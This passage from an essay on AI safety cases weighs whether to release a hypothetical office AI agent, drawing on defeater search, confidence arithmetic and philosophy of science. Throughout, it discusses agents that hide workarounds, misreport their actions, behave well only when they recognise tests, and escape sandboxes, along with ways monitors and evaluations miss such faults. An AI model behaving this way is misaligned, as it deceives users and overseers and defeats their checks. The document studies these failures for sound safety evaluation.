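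Leveson's remedy suits aircraft better than AI agents that do office work, because regulators have almost no precedent for such agents. But her diagnosis probably applies more strongly to AI than to aviation. An AI developer often writes the argument for deploying a system, reviews it and decides whether to deploy, so nobody involved starts out wanting to find a fault.

### Searching for defeaters

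A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in an argument. Someone who did not write the case should have the job of looking for defeaters, and it helps if they gain something by finding them.

The searcher writes down how each box in the argument could be wrong. Each doubt has to be a claim that could turn out true or false. "The test may be unrealistic" is too vague to answer, but the company can check a claim such as "Most conflicting instructions in real mailboxes are months old, and in the test they were all from the same day."

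Doubts about the claim deserve more time than they usually get. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that the failures behind modern aircraft accidents were in the safety requirements themselves, and that none came from failing to check the system against those requirements. Before the 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, the office agent's evaluation could test perfectly for the wrong fault.

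Doubts about the evidence concern whether the results are what they appear to be. For example, the log might be incomplete, or the agent might have seen the tasks in training. Doubts about the inference are harder to spot, because the conclusion may not follow even when every fact in the case is correct. *Declare and Justify* lists assumptions behind this inference that developers make whenever they rely on evaluations. They assume that they have thought of all the important threats, that their test tasks adequately represent the real danger, and that they have brought out the model's full abilities. The paper argues that many such assumptions can't currently be justified well, and that regulators should require developers to halt development when a justification is inadequate.

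Suppose the search for the office agent turns up five defeaters:

| The doubt | What it attacks | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that hides a workaround in one task in sixty isn't "faulty" by the company's definition but could do a lot of harm | The claim | Adds these rarer workarounds to branch B, which covers the agent's other failures |
| The log missed actions that the agent took in users' calendars | The evidence | Compares the log with the calendar server's records for all 149 runs and finds no gaps |
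| Engineers changed the system prompt after the test | The inference from the tested agent to version 1.0 | Repeats the test on the version it means to release |
| A faulty agent could go on doing harm during the hour it takes to switch it off | The claim that the switch is fast enough | Accepts this as a residual risk, since the loss *D* already includes that hour, and the head of operations signs for it |
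| A fault that arose by accident would show up in tests less often than a planted one | The inference from planted faults to the real one | Has no answer, and holds the release |

Answering a defeater requires an argument backed by evidence, and a searcher can attack that argument too. For example, the second doubt in the table would reopen if the calendar server's records turned out to be incomplete. Sometimes the better response is to change the system or narrow the claim. The company should keep a record of the defeaters it has answered, because later reviewers will have the same doubts and an update to the agent may make an old answer invalid.

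Accepting a doubt as a residual risk is the easiest treatment to abuse, because it takes only a signature. Bloomfield and Rushby allow it only when the remaining risk is negligible. The doubt about planted faults doesn't qualify, because a test that would catch the real fault only half the time would leave the probability of that fault at almost three times the company's limit. Before the search, the company should also write down what sort of doubt would stop the release, so that the launch date doesn't influence how people judge each one.

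With dozens of defeaters, the company has to choose where to start. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a method for prioritizing them. A rough rule would be to start with the doubt that could change the verdict most, which for this agent is almost certainly whether the test is reliable.

A team can't be sure it has found every doubt, but two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many remain. If one team finds 12 doubts, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, then the second team found two-thirds of the first team's doubts. If it also found two-thirds of all the doubts there are, the total is 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one remains. But two teams from the same company will tend to overlook the same things, so the true total is probably higher.

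### Assurance 2.0 and neural networks

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases, has two strict requirements. Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The overall argument should also be indefeasible, which they define as meaning that "no credible new information would change the judgement". A finished case may leave a defeater unanswered only if somebody has accepted it as a residual risk.

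They also ask how much each piece of evidence adds, and whether it would support the opposite claim nearly as well. One measure they recommend compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose a sound office agent would pass the test 90% of the time. If the test is 80% reliable, a faulty agent would pass 20% of the time, so a pass is 4.5 times as likely from a sound agent. At 30% reliability the ratio is only about 1.3, even though "the agent passed all its trials" would look just as good in the safety case.

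Engineers can sometimes meet the indefeasibility standard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of someone who fears that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. One reply is that such an explosion is very improbable. A much stronger reply is that the core does not contain enough fissile material, and it is hard to imagine a discovery that would overturn that.

Nobody can currently say anything comparable about the behaviour of a large neural network. Strong assurance for ordinary software comes from knowing how the program works, but developers seldom know how a model's learned behaviour works. So they have to test the model from the outside, and Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests give "very low confidence". Credible new information about recent models has also continued to emerge. OpenAI's long-running model found a hole in a sandbox that had a good record, and one of Anthropic's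 audits missed a model that misbehaved only after several sessions with the same memory file.

Similarly, an engineer might find that the office agent behaves differently when two managers give conflicting orders, which would immediately change the verdict. Branch A of the company's argument, which puts the probability of the fault below 1%, therefore can't meet the standard. It's hard to see how any claim of that form could, because the probability reflects what the reviewers know today and should change when they learn more.

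The standard may still be useful for the parts of a system that are not neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding a poorly understood component with a guard, which is simpler software that checks the component's actions and that engineers can understand completely. The office agent's harness could hold each email until the user confirms it. It could also attach its own list of actions to each of the agent's reports, so the agent could no longer leave out a workaround. The argument would then depend much less on the agent's good character and more on whether a busy secretary reads the list, which testing the agent can't settle either.

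No frontier model can meet this standard, so one could fairly object that it doesn't help people who must decide this month. But Bloomfield and Rushby expect less certainty for everyday systems than for critical ones, and an office agent, though it can do real damage, is less critical than a flight-control computer. A reasonable compromise would be to demand indefeasible arguments for the guards and the off switch, and to state how far the argument about the model falls short.

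### What Feakins and colleagues would change

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method. Their main complaint is about timing. In the work they criticise, the developer builds a model, tests it shortly before release, and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing bad. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and the final tests are only one part of the argument. Critics had assumed that safety cases in older industries come only at the end of development. Habli, a co-author of both papers, rejected that as a false premise, but it seems close to the truth for frontier AI.

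They also object to how some of these arguments are built. One published template places evidence directly below the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. They worry that such documents could become "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's term for the kind of reassurance the Nimrod case provided. None of the AI safety case work they cite had been formally peer reviewed, which they attribute to the speed of the field.

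They want the developer to start with a risk assessment and continue it until the system is retired. The developer lists the hazards, removes the ones it can, and makes the rest less likely or less harmful. It records each hazard and what it did about it in a hazard log. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further. In their example, a model can help with weapons because its training data included relevant material. The developer trains it with human feedback to refuse such requests and adds further safeguards for the cases this misses. That training can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, so the risk owner may have to accept some extra flattery to reduce the weapons risk.

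This would help the office company with something its tests can't address. The reviewers' starting figure of 5% depends on how the agent was developed. If its training rewarded finished tasks and gave nothing for stopping to ask the user, that is an obvious way the suspected fault could have arisen. A hazard log from the first month of development might have led someone to change the reward. The company could then have defended a lower starting figure, and at 4% the agent would have passed with the same test.

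Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a case study of two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Their top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by arguing that each hazard has sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The controls for weapons include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking who its users are, and monitoring its outputs. Those for deceptive alignment include training that makes the model's written reasoning more faithful, looking inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, and using another model to monitor it.

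The case study fairly illustrates an argument that covers a system's whole life, but it is only an outline. The diagram by Feakins and colleagues gives most results as "X%", to be filled in later. If a developer reports that filtering cut harmful answers by 90%, someone must still explain why the remaining 10% is few enough for the control to count as sufficient. The diagram has no step for that, so it partly shares the fault that Feakins and colleagues found in the cyberattack template. Apart from a marker for confidence that the list of hazards is complete, it contains only reasons in favour, so a developer who used it would still need someone to look for defeaters.

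### Why confidence is hard to calculate

After the search for doubts, the people who must decide will want to know how much confidence is left. One way to state this is to count the doubts that have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called Baconian probability, written as the number of resolved defeaters against the total, so 17|20 means that three of twenty are still open. The measure shows how much work is unfinished, but it treats all doubts as equal. By Haddon-Cave's figure, a reviewer could have scored the Nimrod case at about 60|100, and the score would not have shown that one of the forty open risks was a fire nobody could put out. An author can also raise the score by adding easy doubts and answering them.

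Another way is to give each sub-claim a probability and multiply the probabilities. If an argument needs ten sub-claims and the reviewers are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This shows how quickly small doubts add up, but the 60% is correct only if the sub-claims are independent, and they seldom are. For the office agent, the claim that the test would expose the fault and the claim that other failures are rare both depend on how closely the test mailboxes resemble real ones, so a poor resemblance would cast doubt on both.

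If the ten sub-claims are not independent, the chance that the argument holds could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the only thing that could make any of them false is a single mistaken assumption that would make them all false. It is 50% if no two can be false together, because the ten doubts of 5% then add up. Subtracting their sum from 100% gives a safe lower limit however the sub-claims are connected. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a worst-case calculation along these lines. Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), describes a pattern that sums the significance of the doubts and adjusts the confidence accordingly.

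Multiplication also gives thorough authors a lower total. Suppose a reviewer splits one of the ten sub-claims into two and again feels 95% sure of each half. The total drops from 60% to 57%, although she has learned nothing about the system. An author who leaves out an awkward sub-claim gets a higher total, because omitting it has the same effect on the calculation as being certain of it.

Researchers have proposed more sophisticated methods, some using Bayesian networks, which represent how claims depend on one another, and others using Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets people assign part of their belief to "don't know". Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve of these proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). Proponents had generally supported their methods with an example where the answer looked plausible,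 not with an experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway altered these examples and found that every method could give implausible results. For instance, a method that takes something like an average could give high confidence in the office agent even if nobody had tried the off switch.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that methods for measuring confidence need validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system, but they did not show that measuring it is impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby largely agree. They call the available ways of putting a probability on a case "fairly weak" and see their main value in deciding how much effort a given risk deserves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to AI with a similarly modest aim, which is to make useful comparisons between arguments even if no absolute figure is trustworthy. Comparison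 seems the right use for now. A company can use such a calculation to learn that the second draft of its safety case is better than the first, without believing that either is 87% sound.

### The effect of doubt about the argument

A simpler calculation avoids most of these problems by assuming the worst. Peter Bishop and colleagues derived it for safety-critical software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Let *p* now be the risk that the argument arrives at, and let *x* be the argument doubt, the probability that the argument rests on a false assumption or a faulty step. With probability 1 − *x* the argument is sound and the risk is *p*. With probability *x* it is unsound. In that case it gives no information about the risk, so a cautious reviewer treats the failure as certain. The worst-case risk is therefore

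*x* + (1 − *x*)*p*

This result requires very high confidence when *p* is small. An engineer with an argument for a failure rate of one in ten thousand would have to be about 99.91% sure that the argument was sound to claim a rate of one in a thousand.

For the office agent, which passed its test, *p* is 1.16%. If doubt about the argument is 2%, the worst-case risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0116, or about 3.1%. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from doubt about the argument, which more trials can't reduce. Even a perfect test would leave the worst case at 2%, twice the company's limit.

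The 2% must cover only doubts that the 1.16% leaves out. The reviewers' 80% reliability figure already allows for a faulty agent that behaves well because it recognises the test, so counting that possibility again would exaggerate the risk. The remaining doubts include mistakes in the arithmetic, a wrong starting figure, and whatever nobody has thought of.

Treating the fault as certain whenever the argument fails is also very pessimistic. If one of the reviewers' steps turned out to be wrong, they would probably go back to something like their original 5%, and the total risk would then be only about 1.2%. But the argument also assumes the 5%, so they can't fall back on it if that assumption was the one that was wrong. For this agent the decision is the same either way, because both totals are above the 1% limit. If the agent passed a second, independent test and *p* fell to about 0.3%, the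 total would be about 0.4% with the 5% fallback and 2.3% in the worst case, so reviewers would release the agent only if they used the fallback.

Nobody has a good way to measure *x*. A figure of 2% means that about one such argument in fifty is unsound, and no company has a long enough record of AI safety cases to check that. The figure may well be optimistic. The Nimrod case went through two organisations and an independent adviser, and its fatal gap remained. Six outsiders found a serious objection to the main premise of Google DeepMind's unusually careful scheming case. The company can try to lower *x* by answering more defeaters, bringing in people who would be happy to see the case fail, and perhaps using a simpler argument. If *p* is 0.3% for the agent, the company would have to get *x* below about 0.7% to meet its limit in the worst case.

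## Why considerations other than test results may count

The office agent passed all 149 trials, but at least three kinds of agent could have produced that record. One follows its users' instructions everywhere. Another follows them only when it recognises a test. A third can work around an instruction and hide that it did so, but the testers never gave it tasks or tools that would have led it to do this. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible theories and isn't enough to show which is true. To believe it has the first kind of agent, the company needs a reason beyond the test record.

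### What the test record can't decide

*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) calculates how often a decision based only on a system's pre-release record can be wrong. Suppose a safe system and a harmful one would leave exactly the same record. Any rule that uses only the record must then treat them alike. If the rule gives no verdict 20% of the time, it releases or withholds the system the other 80%. Releasing is wrong for the harmful system and withholding is wrong for the safe one, so the two error rates add up to 80%, and at least one must be 40% or more, however the rule is designed.

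The result is less alarming than it sounds because it doesn't account for how likely a system is to be harmful. A company that always releases will be wrong about every harmful system, which may be tolerable if only one system in a thousand is harmful. But the company can't learn that rate from a test record that a harmful system and a harmless one would share.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about models that misbehave only on a rare set of inputs. If one input in 100,000 triggered the fault, 149 random tests would have at most a 0.15% chance of including such an input. If none of the tests included one, a tester who started with even odds between the faulty model and a sound one should still have even odds. For this kind of fault, a perfect score would likewise leave the reviewers' 5% unchanged.

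Testing is still useful. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), which proves a related result, concludes only that behavioural tests identify a group of models that comply under the tested conditions. That group includes the well-behaved agent and may also include the other two.

### Ties that a further test could break

New evidence can break some ties. Dana Tulodziecki recounts in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025) that physicists long had a particle theory and a wave theory of light that explained many of the same effects, until new experiments favoured waves. The office company can try to break its own ties this way. To find out whether the testers missed an ability, it can train a copy of the agent to hide workarounds and see how good the copy becomes at this.

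Test awareness is harder to investigate, but suppressing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can help. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic model that showed almost no misalignment in evaluations but misbehaved more when its test awareness was suppressed. It had therefore scored well partly because it could recognise the tests.

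*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes another experiment. Researchers would push a model away from its usual behaviour for a while, then stop and see whether it returned to that behaviour without the original prompt or reward. They would compare it with a control model that behaves identically in tests for a different reason, such as training that taught it to respond to signs of a test. The control is the most useful part for the office company. If a test can't distinguish the agent from a copy that the company has deliberately made test-aware, passing it is little evidence that the agent isn't test-aware too.

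Sometimes the test results fit both a system that will behave well and one that won't, and no further testing before release can show which it is. For example, an agent might misbehave only after four months in a client's live mailbox, where real money and real disputes are involved. The company could find out by running the agent there for four months, but that would mean deploying it.

A determined critic can also keep a tie going forever by saying, each time the agent passes a more realistic test, that it recognised that test as well. Scientists have sometimes been right to rescue a theory by adding an assumption like this, so the critic's reply isn't necessarily an excuse. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained the odd orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. But when he explained Mercury's odd orbit the same way in 1859, the planet he proposed, Vulcan,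 turned out not to exist.

The philosopher André Kukla once imagined a world that behaves normally whenever anyone observes it and differently the rest of the time. No physicist has to worry about this theory, although it fits every observation. The corresponding theory about an AI agent is that it behaves differently when it isn't being tested. This theory fits the agent's test results equally well, but it deserves to be taken seriously because other models do recognise tests and sometimes behave differently in them. We can treat the two theories differently because we know something about how the physical world and AI models work, and that knowledge comes from outside the record of observations or test results.

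### Theoretical virtues

Theoretical virtues might give a reason to prefer one of these theories to the others. Thomas Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

The usual example is the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy, which John D. Norton retells in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* (2021). Both systems could predict where the planets would appear, but only Copernicus could explain why they seem to loop backwards in a coordinated way. In his system, this happens because we watch them all from the same moving Earth. Ptolemy's followers had to treat the coordination as a coincidence.

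*Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (Keas, 2017) expands the list to twelve virtues in four classes, and several are relevant to deciding whether to release an AI agent. They are virtues of a theory about the agent, such as "it behaves well because its training taught it to stop and ask", and the agent itself need not have them.

| Virtue | Class | What it would mean for a theory of the agent's good behaviour |
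|---|---|---|
| Causal adequacy | Evidential | It names something that could plausibly produce the behaviour |
| Internal coherence | Coherential | It doesn't need a separate excuse for each odd run |
| Universal coherence | Coherential | It agrees with what people know about similar agents |
| Unification | Aesthetic | It covers email, calendars and expense claims alike |
| Durability | Diachronic (shown over time) | It has correctly predicted the results of later tests |

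Simplicity and explanatory depth are on the list too, and they are probably the most disputed when the question is whether to deploy something.

A good theory can lack one of these virtues. Geologists accepted plate tectonics in the late 1960s although, as Keas notes, they still had no adequate account of what moved the plates. Virtues can also conflict. In *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing* (2025), Mohammadian cites Samir Okasha's argument that no unique procedure could turn rankings of theories on each virtue into a choice of theory.

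For AI, there is often no theory to assess. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) observes that most AI research doesn't aim to produce theories that predict accurately across different experiments. If the company can say only that its agent passed its evaluations, it has offered no theory whose virtues could be assessed.

### Why a virtue should count

Keas defines theoretical virtues as traits that show a theory "is probably true or worth accepting". Philosophers disagree about which of the two these traits show.

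Scientific realists, who think that our best theories are at least roughly true, usually treat a theory's virtues as signs that it is true. Samuel Schindler, for example, argues that a theory with all five of Kuhn's virtues is likely to be true. If so, a theory of the agent's good behaviour that has such virtues would be a direct reason to think the fault less likely.

Tulodziecki objects that false theories have the virtues too. In the mid-nineteenth century, many doctors thought cholera came mainly from miasmas, vapours given off by rotting matter. John Snow thought it spread through contaminated water. Both theories explained a good deal, and the best experts disagreed about which explained more. The miasma theory wasn't even roughly true, since nothing like a miasma survives in the theory that replaced it.

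A realist can fairly reply that a virtue doesn't have to be an infallible sign of truth. A medical test is useful even if some healthy people test positive, and a virtue would be evidence of truth if true theories had it more often than false ones. But nobody has counted how often true and false theories have each virtue. Tulodziecki also gives a good reason to expect virtues to help little in the disputes that matter most, since experts argue for decades only about theories that all have considerable virtues. The theory that the agent behaves well only in tests is itself simple and accounts for every test result.

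Accepting a theory, as van Fraassen describes it, resembles accepting a system for use. He thinks that virtues other than consistency and fit with the observable facts are reasons to use a theory, not to believe it. For example, a manager might have good reason to prefer a simple account of an AI agent because her staff can remember it, but that doesn't make the account more likely to be true.

But she also needs beliefs about next week. As Gideon Rosen's comparison showed, she can't get them from the runs so far alone, and a theory's convenience doesn't help. Van Fraassen can answer with what he calls voluntarism, roughly the view that people can rationally go beyond their evidence, with no rule of reason fixing how. Mohammadian explains that, on this view, a disagreement about the worth of explanatory power may be an acceptable difference in stance. That seems tolerable in a dispute about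 unobservable particles, but much less so when a manager's stance exposes other people's secretaries to harm.

Norton instead thinks that a virtue has no force of its own and guides us well only when it stands in for facts about the case at hand. Suppose A is a claim about astronomy and B an unrelated claim about economics. The theory "A and B" implies A, but discovering that A is true doesn't support B unless some further fact connects the two.

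An agent's following instructions in tests is related to its following them in clients' offices, but inferring one from the other requires an assumption that connects them. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves something similar for physical systems. If engineers have observed a system only under certain conditions, adding a force that acts only under other conditions would leave every observation the same. Any conclusion about the untested conditions therefore needs an assumption that links them to the tested ones. For the office agent, the assumption might be that it receives no information in an office that it didn't also receive in the tests, and engineers can check at least part of that.

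One can object that this only moves the problem, because the connecting fact is usually a generalisation too and needs support from other facts, which need support in turn. Norton has replied in later work that facts can support one another like the stones of an arch, with none of them as the foundation. Whether or not this reply succeeds, reviewers can often stop at a fact that nobody disputes, such as what the training logs contain. Sometimes they won't be able to reach such a fact, and then they should admit that the virtue gave them less support than they thought.

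Norton's account is the most useful of the three for deciding on a release, because it turns a vague preference into a question people can investigate. A reviewer who prefers one theory because it is more unified has to find out whether anything about this agent makes that theory more likely to be right.

Although Tulodziecki criticizes realism, she thinks virtues count when they help investigators achieve their actual aims. The theory that fairies cause the tides is unified, but it doesn't help anyone predict the tides on a complicated coastline. So virtues can rule out rival theories that don't serve those aims, and suggest where to look next. They seldom settle a live dispute, because each serious rival has virtues that help investigators, and by the time one theory is clearly ahead, the experts are already starting to agree.

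This gives a sensible result for the office agent. The company can ignore a claim that the agent will turn against its users on an arbitrary date in 2031, unless someone can point to something that would cause this. But it has to take seriously the theory that the agent recognises tests, because that theory helps explain what researchers have found in other models and suggests experiments.

### A test for any proposed consideration

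The company can decide what to count without settling this debate. A proposed consideration should affect the decision only if it changes at least one of the following:

- the probability of harm
- the chance that somebody will notice harm and correct it
- whether the people affected get the account of the decision that they have a right to

The benefits of a release matter too, but they are already part of *W*, the loss from withholding a sound agent.

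Knowledge of how the company trained the agent clearly counts, because it affects the reviewers' estimate, before testing, of the probability that the agent has the fault. Suppose they learn from the training logs that the agent was rewarded for finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, and raise their estimate from 5% to 10%. After a clean test, the probability is 2.4%. If they learn instead that it was rewarded for stopping to ask, and lower their estimate to 2%, the probability after the same clean test is 0.45%. The company's limit is 1%, so the reviewers would reject the agent in the first case and accept it in the second, even though the test results are the same.

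Such evidence may come from other systems. Tulodziecki describes an argument by Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin that evidence can support a theory indirectly. Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in water, supported atomic theory by supporting statistical mechanics, a larger body of theory connected with it. Similarly, if five other agents trained with the same reward turned out to hide workarounds, this would support the claim that the reward tends to produce such agents, and therefore the claim that the office agent hides workarounds too. The reviewers must check that they hadn't already counted this evidence in their 5%. Developers can also be wrong about their own training, as Anthropic was when an error exposed some of its models' reasoning to the software that rewarded them.

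Combining different kinds of evidence also changes the probability of harm, provided that the sources would fail for different reasons. If a second test of a different design had the same false alarm rate as the first, it would have to catch only about 23 of every 100 faulty agents that had passed the first test to bring the probability of the fault below 1%.

A second source of evidence can be a check of the system's components rather than its behaviour. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves that if a deployed system passes any finite set of output tests, some other system with at least one different component would pass them too. A better grader can't fix this, but the company can partly fix it by comparing the model, prompt and settings that are running with the ones it tested.

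Ease of correction counts because it reduces *D*, the loss from releasing a faulty agent. It is not evidence about whether the agent has the fault, so it is a reason for use in van Fraassen's sense. Suppose the company adds a feature that restores altered documents and expense claims. If people notice half of the harm in time, and the feature repairs four-fifths of what they notice, *D* falls by 40%, from 99 to about 59 times *W*. The limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%, and the agent, at 1.2%, would qualify.

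People should be suspicious of this result, because the company thought of the feature only after the agent had narrowly missed the limit. The result is legitimate only if the feature is real, the company has tried it out, and the original figure of 99 didn't already account for it. The estimate that people notice half the harm may also be too high, because the fault partly consists of leaving things out of reports. If the test catches the fault only 49% of the time, which is consistent with the planted-fault results, the probability is 2.9% and the feature isn't enough.

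A developer's trust in its own product is a weak reason to deploy it. That trust would be evidence if the developer were much less likely to feel it about a faulty agent than about a sound one. Suppose the team would be confident in 95% of sound agents and 90% of faulty ones. Its confidence would then lower the probability of the fault only from 1.16% to 1.10%, and these figures may overstate how well a team that has spent a year on the product can tell the two apart. The team's trust also doesn't help anyone correct harm, and may make the team slower to look for it. Nor does it give a client's staff an account they could check.

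The team's knowledge may still matter a great deal. If the team is confident because it has read 2,000 logs, the reviewers should ask for the logs. A promise to pay for any harm the agent causes would also count, because it gives the company a reason to find faults early.

### Epistemic and moral justification

A company can correctly predict how its agent will behave and still be wrong to release it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish epistemic justification for using a model, which concerns whether its output is reliable, from moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people it makes decisions about. Reliability isn't enough, though they regard it as something like a precondition, since an unreliable model will almost inevitably be unfair to somebody.

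One reason is that a model can reliably predict the wrong thing. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train a model to predict something else. Huang and Grote mention using health costs to represent health needs. A model could predict costs almost perfectly and still direct care away from people who need it but have had little money spent on them.

Reliability is also an average. If the office agent handled 99.9% of expense claims correctly, all its mistakes could still fall on the 1% of staff with unusual contracts, and it would get one in ten of their claims wrong. Sometimes the task itself is also harmful. If a manager told the agent to search her staff's calendars for signs of job interviews, it would do more harm by obeying perfectly than by making mistakes.

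People may also have a claim to an explanation when a system decides something important about them. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person it affects gets enough information to demand that it be revoked. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. A person who contests a decision has to find the error in it, which is a different task from the developer's task of showing that the model is reliable overall. Learning that the agent is right 99.9% of the time gives very little help to an employee who is contesting a rejected expense claim.

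A common remedy is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the outcome, such as "the agent would have approved this claim if it had been £20 lower". Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough, because such explanations are poor at exposing errors in the data. If the agent misread the receipt, the employee could lower her claim next time and never discover the mistake. They suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions.

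Some critics think demands like these hold machines to a higher standard than people. They have a point, since finance departments reject claims every day without much explanation. But an employee can usually ask a clerk what went wrong.

Norton rejects Rudner's claim that scientists make ethical judgements simply as scientists, but agrees that they make them when their work affects other people. Releasing an agent affects other people, so even if a second test lowered the probability of the fault to 0.3%, the company shouldn't let the agent reject expense claims until staff can appeal to a person. It could release the agent to manage calendars in the meantime.

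## Weighing simplicity

Someone on the office agent's team might tell the reviewers to worry less about the agent because it is simple. The reviewers would first need to know what is simple, because the word could apply to four things:

- the whole deployed system, including the monitor and any guards
- the model, which is the trained neural network inside the agent
- the hypothesis that explains the test results, such as "the agent follows its users' instructions"
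- the safety argument for releasing the agent

A simpler system can require a longer argument that it is acceptable to deploy. If the company adds a guard that holds every outgoing email until the user confirms it, the system has one more part that can break. But the argument gets shorter, because for email it depends much less on whether the test would have exposed the fault. Removing the monitor would simplify the system, but the company would then have to show much more about the model. A hypothesis can also be much simpler than the system it describes, as when a few words describe a network with billions of parameters.

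### Simple systems and redundant ones

Engineers like simple systems partly because people can check them. Doubling the components from five to ten raises the number of pairs that could affect each other, and so need analysis, from 10 to 45. Extra parts can also fail without anyone noticing. If the office agent's monitor stopped working one night, everything would look normal until the agent did something the monitor should have caught.

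A safety device is another part that can fail. In 1966, a metal plate added as a safety measure to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Charles Perrow discusses the accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and argues that safety devices can cause accidents in very complicated systems.

Engineers still add redundant parts so that one can fail harmlessly. If three devices each fail once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them is wrong about three times in a million. Hardware failures caused by wear are often independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion doesn't immediately follow for software, whose faults are design mistakes.

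*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

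Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed, roughly ten times as many tests as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Different programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one looked for only one of the two possible angles when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. A shared teacher doesn't explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all turned up at both universities.

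Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and they concluded only that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They also noted that redundancy can make a system less reliable overall, because it adds components. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

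N-version programming was rare for decades because writing a program several times was expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models write code cheaply. But versions written by one language model would probably share even more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

The office agent's monitor may have the same weakness if the company builds it on the same language model as the agent. Suppose the agent works around an instruction in one long task in 50, and the monitor misses one such case in ten. If the misses are unrelated to why the agent went wrong, one task in 500 goes wrong unnoticed. But if the agent went wrong because it misread the instruction, the monitor may misread it too. If the monitor then misses half the cases, the rate rises to one task in 100. A plain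 log of every action doesn't depend on interpreting the instruction, so it may be a better addition than a second monitor of the same kind.

### The Occam bound

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. A theorem called the Occam bound applies a similar idea to models. When a developer picks a model because it makes few errors on *n* examples, its error rate on those examples is probably lower than its true error rate. The bound limits how far the true error rate can exceed the observed one.

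The derivation starts with a single model that the developer chose before seeing any examples. If the examples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts the chance that its true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than ε at no more than

e^(−2*n*ε²)

The developer actually chooses among a vast number of models, and one of them might do well by luck. So before seeing the examples, she fixes a code that gives every possible model its own string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. She also decides on a total chance of being wrong, δ, and gives a model with an *L*-bit string the share δ × 2^(−*L*). Because of the rule about the strings, the shares can't add up to more than δ. Setting e^(−2*n*ε²) equal to a model's share and solving for ε gives the form of the bound that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues use in *Requential Coding* (2026):

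ε = √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

With probability at least 1 − δ, no model's true error rate exceeds its observed one by more than its own ε. With a million examples and a δ of 0.05, ε is about 0.06 for a model with a 10,000-bit description and about 0.59 for one with a million-bit description. The larger value is useless for yes-or-no questions because random guessing is wrong only half the time.

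The developer must fix the code before she sees the examples. Otherwise she could wait to see which model did best, give it the one-bit string "0", and claim a gap of about 0.001, even if the model had memorised the examples. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) states this requirement in terms of a prior, a weighting of the possible models that must not depend on the data. She may otherwise choose any code. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) explains that an unsuitable prior only loosens the bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that the developer may use any procedure to find the model.

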